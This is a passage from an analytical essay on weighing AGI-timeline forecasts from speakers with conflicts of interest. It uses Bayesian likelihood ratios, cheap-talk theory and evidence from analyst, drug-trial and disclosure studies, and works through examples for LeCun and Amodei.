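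| Conduct matches speech? | Yes, he left a senior post at Meta to build the alternative | Raising billions for frontier models fits either belief | Alphabet's spending fits either belief | The six-week delay fits his warnings, and the computing contracts fit either belief |
| Repeated where a false claim is costly? | — | — | — | In part, since the prospectus is bold about scale and guarded about timing |
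| Record of dated forecasts | Wrong about the pushed table, right to reject Musk's date | — | — | Too early on AI-written code, though right about the direction |

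## Calculating how much to discount a claim

The tests in the previous section can give conflicting results for the same person, as they do for Amodei. After weighing those results, a listener still has to decide how much his next forecast should change her own. She can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A 50% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 1, and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is

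odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the statement if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. If a speaker would say the same thing either way, the ratio is 1 and the listener should not change their beliefs, however confident the speaker sounds.

### A speaker who sometimes follows his interest

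Suppose AGI is either near-term or far off. A skeptic who has studied the question has a private view that is right 80% of the time. He also runs a company that gains if people think AGI is far off. With probability *b* he says "far" to help the company, whatever his private view. Otherwise he reports his private view.

If AGI really is far, he says so when he follows the interest, and also when he is honest and right. The chance is *b* + 0.8(1 − *b*). If AGI is near, he says "far" when he follows the interest, and also when he is honest but mistaken. That chance is *b* + 0.2(1 − *b*). So

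likelihood ratio = [*b* + 0.8(1 − *b*)] ÷ [*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*)].

The table starts a listener at even odds and has the skeptic say "far".

| *b* | Chance he says "far" if AGI is far | Chance he says "far" if AGI is near | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new chance that AGI is far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 2.13 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 60% |
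| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.07 | 52% |

A modest interest, with *b* at only 0.25, cuts the ratio to little more than half its original value. But the ratio never falls below 1, even when *b* is 1, so the skeptic's statement can become worthless, though it cannot become evidence that AGI is near. A listener who becomes more confident in LLMs because LeCun criticises them while selling an alternative has discounted his claim too much.

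Few listeners start at even odds. A listener who thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI is far off starts at odds of 4 to 1. When *b* is 0.5, they would multiply those odds by 1.5 and get 6 to 1, or about 86%.

An interested insider's claim can be more informative than a disinterested outsider's. Suppose the insider's private view is right 90% of the time because he has seen unreleased models, while the outsider's is right 70% of the time. The outsider's likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. The insider's depends on *b*, the probability that he would make the claim whatever he believed. It is about 2.8 if *b* is 0.25 and 1.7 if *b* is 0.5. The two claims are equally informative when *b* is one third.

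### When the speaker goes against the interest

If the same skeptic says "near", he must be reporting his private view, because he would say "far" if he were following his interest. The chance that he says "near" is 0.8(1 − *b*) if AGI is near and 0.2(1 − *b*) if it is far. The factor (1 − *b*) cancels, so the ratio is 4 and the listener moves from 50% to 80%, as she would for a speaker with no interest. A larger *b* makes such statements rarer but no less credible.

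This calculation works only if the listener is right about which answer the speaker's interest favours. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for faster research went against one of the company's interests and served another. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and the interest is equally likely to favour "near" or "far". The chance of hearing "near" is then 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65 if AGI is near and 0.35 if it is far, so hearing "near" raises the listener's estimate only to 65%.

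### Two speakers with opposite interests

Suppose a skeptic with a stake in "far" says "far", and an optimist with a stake in "near" says "near". If each has a *b* of 0.5 and a private view that is right 80% of the time, the skeptic's claim multiplies the odds of "far" by 1.5 and the optimist's divides them by 1.5. The two changes cancel, so a listener who gave "far" a 30% chance before should still give it 30%.

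Many people split the difference between the two forecasts, which rewards whoever exaggerates more. If the optimist says 2028 and the skeptic says 2060, the midpoint is 2044. If the skeptic then changes his answer to 2100, the midpoint moves to 2064, although the listener has learned nothing except that he still says "far". Splitting the difference also gives both speakers the same weight, which is right only if they are equally accurate and equally affected by their interests. If the skeptic's *b* is 0.25 and the optimist's is 0.5, the combined ratio is 2.13 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.4, and a listener who started at even odds should give "far" a probability of 59%.

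### Five speakers with one interest

Agreement is impressive when people reach it separately. If five skeptics all say "far", each has a *b* of 0.5, and nothing links their biases or their mistakes, the ratios multiply:

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 7.6.

That would take a listener from 50% to 88%.

But suppose that the five share one interest, for instance because they all own shares in the same company, and that it moves all of them or none. With probability 0.5 they all say "far" regardless. Otherwise each reports an honest view, and all five say "far" with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328 if AGI is far and 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003 if it is near. The ratio is

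(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.328) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0003) ≈ 1.33,

which takes the listener only to 57%.

Five of these skeptics are less convincing than one, whose ratio is 1.5. Five honest people who are each right 80% of the time would all agree only about a third of the time, so the skeptics' unanimity is a sign that their interest is influencing what they say. With ten speakers the ratio falls to about 1.1. For the same reason, the number of signatures adds little to the content of a letter like the one 25 companies signed in July in defence of open weights.

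If four of the five say "far" and one says "near", the shared interest cannot have influenced them, so all five were honest and the ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 64. That is far too high, because real interests do not switch on and off for a whole group at once, but a group whose members sometimes disagree does deserve more trust than one whose members never do. For most real groups, the ratio is between 1.33 and 7.6.

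### Why exact dates from interested speakers mean little

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that cost nothing to make and that the audience cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a better-informed speaker's goals differ slightly from the audience's, and the audience knows this, the speaker will in effect reveal only the range in which the truth lies.

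Suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years. A skeptic knows the date and wants his audience to believe it is five years later. If the audience took his dates literally, he would add five years. If they then subtracted five, he would add ten, and so on, so they couldn't rely on any exact date he gave.

A vaguer statement can still be credible. If he tells them only "within ten years" or "later than that", listeners who hear "within ten years" settle on the middle of the range, year 5, and those who hear "later" settle on year 25. If AGI is coming in year 10, he wants them to believe year 15, which is equally far from 5 and 25, so he has no reason to prefer either statement. If it is coming sooner, "within ten years" leaves them closer to what he wants, and if it is coming later, "later" does, so he has no reason to lie. But if he wanted to shift their belief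 by ten years instead of five, he would say "later" in every case and they would learn nothing.

A listener can therefore learn something from whether an interested skeptic says "soon" or "not soon", but little from whether he says 2045 or 2055. In the example, "within ten years" narrows the range to ten years and "later" narrows it only to 30, so the answer that goes against his interest is again the more informative one. For an optimist, the directions are reversed.

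According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can reveal everything he knows if he and his audience want exactly the same thing. If one's gain is always the other's loss, the result is "babbling", in which the audience learns nothing. Founders and their investors fall between these extremes, since both lose if the company fails.

### Where a value of *b* could come from

The calculation needs a value for *b*, and nobody has measured one for AGI forecasts. Other fields have compared experts who have an interest with experts who do not. If disinterested experts give the favourable answer a share *q* of the time, interested ones should give it *s* = *b* + (1 − *b*)*q* of the time, so

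*b* = (*s* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*).

#### Stock analysts

Banks that manage a company's initial public offering also employ analysts who advise investors on whether to buy the shares. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied 391 American offerings from 1990 and 1991, comparing analysts at the bank that managed each offering with analysts at other firms.

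In the month after analysts could first comment, those at the managing bank issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than outside analysts did. In the 30 trading days before a "buy" from the managing bank, the shares had done 1.6% worse than those of similar-sized companies, while shares that outsiders recommended had done 4.1% better. A year later, 41% of the managing banks' picks had beaten similar companies, against 51% of the outsiders' picks. Of the 14 largest banks, 12 did better when they recommended companies that were not their clients, so differences in skill do not explain the gap.

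Investors noticed the conflict of interest but did not discount enough for it. A "buy" from the managing bank raised the share price by 2.7%, compared with 4.4% for one from an outsider, although a difference of that size could be chance. If it was real, investors gave the managing bank's advice about 60% as much weight as an outsider's. But over the following year, the managing banks' picks underperformed the outsiders' by an average of 18 percentage points.

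This is in some ways the closest parallel to AGI forecasting, because the analysts had money at stake and made public predictions that could later be checked. But an analyst who rates dozens of companies soon has a track record, while an executive who predicts when AGI will arrive may not be proved wrong for decades. The study also doesn't establish how the bias arose. A company might choose a bank because the bank's analysts already liked the company, just as investors choose founders who already believe in a method.

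#### Drug trials

Medicine has much more data on sponsorship. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers that compared sponsored with unsponsored studies, found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often. The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of method and did better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment).

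As with Goldman's cancer drugs, sponsors may have picked the more promising products. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. A drug still looked substantially better when its maker paid for the trial. In one of Oostrom's examples, reported by ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker funded alone, but in only one of three with other funding. Oostrom found that selective publication was an important part of the explanation, and that registering trials in advance might prevent it.

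The table applies the formula for *b* to these studies and to the cancer-drug figures that Goldman cited. Cochrane reports only ratios, so its rows use an assumed figure of 50% for the share of unsponsored studies that were favourable. The analysts' row uses the share of new ratings that were "buy".

| Evidence | Favourable without the interest | Favourable with it | Implied *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
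| Analysts' ratings of newly listed shares | 65% | 71% | 0.16 |
| Cochrane, results | 50% (assumed) | 64% | 0.27 |
| Cochrane, conclusions | 50% (assumed) | 67% | 0.34 |
| Effexor against Prozac | 33% | 86% | 0.79 |
| Cancer-drug studies | 62% | 95% | 0.87 |

These values are too far apart to average. The Effexor figure depends on three trials, and if two of them had favoured the drug instead of one, *b* would be 0.57. The analysts' figure is probably too low, since their later results were much worse than a slight excess of "buy" ratings would suggest. Many comparisons are unusable because the groups overlap. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials with only industry funding and 80.1% of those with mixed funding, but companies helped to pay for both groups.

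Sponsors can influence how researchers frame the question, design and conduct the study, analyse the data, choose which results to report, and describe them (Medical Xpress, 2017). Some of these influences have counterparts in forecasting. An executive who predicts AGI can choose a definition that fits his date, mention only the benchmarks that support him, and put a bold headline on a cautious estimate. Cochrane's finding about conclusions probably applies best to forecasting, so when a company publishes both a measurement and an interpretation, the listener should discount the interpretation more.

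#### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey that gave AGI dates separately for industry and academia would be more direct evidence. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 published researchers in October 2023 and found that most groups responded to the survey at similar rates. In a blog post about the survey, AI Impacts asked whether people from academia and industry have different views but did not answer the question there.

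*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. The academics were more skeptical that AI research by AI would lead to explosive growth. But the sample is small, 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part, and the study did not produce a median date for each group.

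Even a large survey that found a clear gap between lab staff and academics would not be enough to calculate *b*. Lab staff may expect AGI sooner because they see models that academics do not. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join a lab. Academics have interests too, so they are not a neutral comparison group.

An older survey shows how large a gap can appear without much money involved. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked several groups when there would be a 50% chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a median answer of 2040 among people who had attended a conference on AGI and 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that AGI researchers might be predisposed to early dates. The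 conference attendees were also the largest group, with 72 of the 170 respondents, and the combined median was also 2040. Few of them could have had much to gain from an early date in 2012, so a listener who attributed the ten-year gap to payment would have given them an undeserved *b*.

### Why disclosing an interest can make advice worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that admitting an interest can backfire, even though it seems to make the listener's job easier. In the experiment, students estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from about three feet away, with advice from other students who had examined the jar closely. Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only some of the estimators paired with those advisers learned of this incentive.

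Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the results in detail. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice above the adviser's own estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess by estimators | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
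| Estimators' average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators trusted the advice less, but the gap between advice and guess grew by only about $2.50, while the advice rose by $4. Their average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right only because the inflated advice happened to offset people's tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual guesses varied widely, and the average error was largest when estimators knew about the conflict of interest.

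Cain and his colleagues suggested that the advisers may have exaggerated strategically, expecting estimators to discount what they said, or that they may have felt morally licensed to mislead people who had been warned. In a second experiment, advisers recommended prices for houses that had sold for $175,000 to about $200,000. Those with an undisclosed reason to aim high suggested $236,137 on average, while those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both explanations further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

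Experimental results differ on how often this happens. Some experiments have found that disclosure helps, and that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, 2020) reply that the favourable experiments often made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. A biased AI executive usually believes most of what he says, and his audience cannot see how far his claims are from the truth.

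In the model, a disclosure can raise *b*. If a skeptic's *b* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 because he feels his audience has been warned, a listener who starts at even odds should end up 55% confident in his claim instead of 60%. A listener who trusts him more for his frankness is adjusting in the wrong direction.

Listeners also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it, an effect known as anchoring. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting answers that were 50% too high or too low. Warning some students that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up or down made no significant difference. In another study that Cain describes, mock jurors heard a plaintiff ask for either $15 million to $50 million or $50 million to $150 million, and the median awards were $15 million and $50 million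 respectively. A dramatic date for AGI could have the same effect on people who think they have dismissed it, so listeners should write down their own estimates before hearing anyone else's.

### What the calculation leaves out

The values of *b* and the 80% accuracy are guesses. For a single statement, a listener unsure of *b* can use her average guess, because both probabilities in the ratio change linearly with *b*. Someone who thinks a speaker is equally likely to be completely honest or completely captured should use 0.5. This shortcut fails when she hears several statements from one person, because they all depend on whether he is honest, just as the five shareholders' statements did.

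Selection, in which organisations pick people for views they already hold, needs a different correction. Imagine 100 sincere researchers with no stake in AGI, each right 80% of the time. If AGI is far, about 80 of them will say so, and if it is near, about 20 will. A conference organiser who wants five skeptics can find them in either case, so the panel's agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1, even though each speaker has a *b* of zero. Finding out how many of the 100 agree with the panel would almost settle whether AGI is near.

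Honest speakers can also make the same mistakes, because they read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks. A benchmark that misleads one of them probably misleads the others. The figure of 7.6 for five separate skeptics is therefore too high for almost any real group, even one without a shared interest.

Some claims need no discount. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable information, which a speaker can withhold but cannot lie about. A computer-checked proof is verifiable. A prospectus falls between the two, because its issuer can lie but lying is expensive. The remaining risk with verifiable claims is that the speaker leaves something out.

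### The procedure, run on a skeptic and an optimist

A listener can put all this together in five steps:

1. Write down her own estimate, and then the exact claim.
2. Set aside any argument that she or an independent expert can check, and judge it on its merits.
3. For the part that rests on the speaker's word, guess how often he is right and how often he follows his interest, using the tests from the previous section.
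4. Calculate the ratio, treating people who share an interest as roughly one speaker.
5. Repeat the calculation with a higher and a lower *b*.

Suppose that she gives near-term AGI a 30% chance, which is more than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply and less than most executives give it. Her figure is the average of two cases she considers equally likely. If systems based on LLMs can reach AGI, she gives it a 50% chance of arriving within five years. If they can't, she gives it a 10% chance, because some other method has to arrive first.

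The skeptic is LeCun, who says that LLMs cannot reach human-level intelligence. She sets aside his argument about compounding errors, which she can check for herself. For the rest, she guesses that he is right 70% of the time, since he was wrong about the pushed table and right to reject Musk's date. She sets his *b* at only 0.1, because he said the same thing at Meta when his employer was promoting its own LLMs. His repetitions since he founded AMI Labs add nothing, as she would have expected them either way. The ratio is

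[0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7] ÷ [0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3] = 0.73 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 2.0,

which raises her chance that LLMs cannot reach AGI from 50% to 66%. Her chance of near-term AGI falls to 0.34 × 50% + 0.66 × 10%, or about 23%. With a *b* of 0.5 it would be 27%, and with a *b* of zero, 22%. His interest hardly matters to this forecast, mainly because his claim leaves other routes to AGI open.

The optimist is Amodei, who said in January 2026 that AI would match Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027. She treats this as a claim that AGI is near, although his definition leaves out physical work. He is also right 70% of the time, by her guess, as he was late on AI-written code but closer than most skeptics. She sets his *b* at 0.4. His company's shares and the direction of his error count against him, while the six-week delay counts in his favour. His ratio is

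[0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7] ÷ [0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3] = 0.82 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 1.4,

which raises her 30% to 38%. With a *b* of 0.6 it would be 34%, and with 0.2, 43%.

Her guess about Amodei's motives therefore matters more than her guess about LeCun's, but she could rely on it less by looking for evidence that doesn't depend on his word. His main reason for expecting rapid progress is that AI speeds up AI research, and METR's outside researchers also found a speed-up at Anthropic. But they worked from the company's own data, which Amodei had also seen, so his forecast and METR's report are not two independent pieces of evidence.
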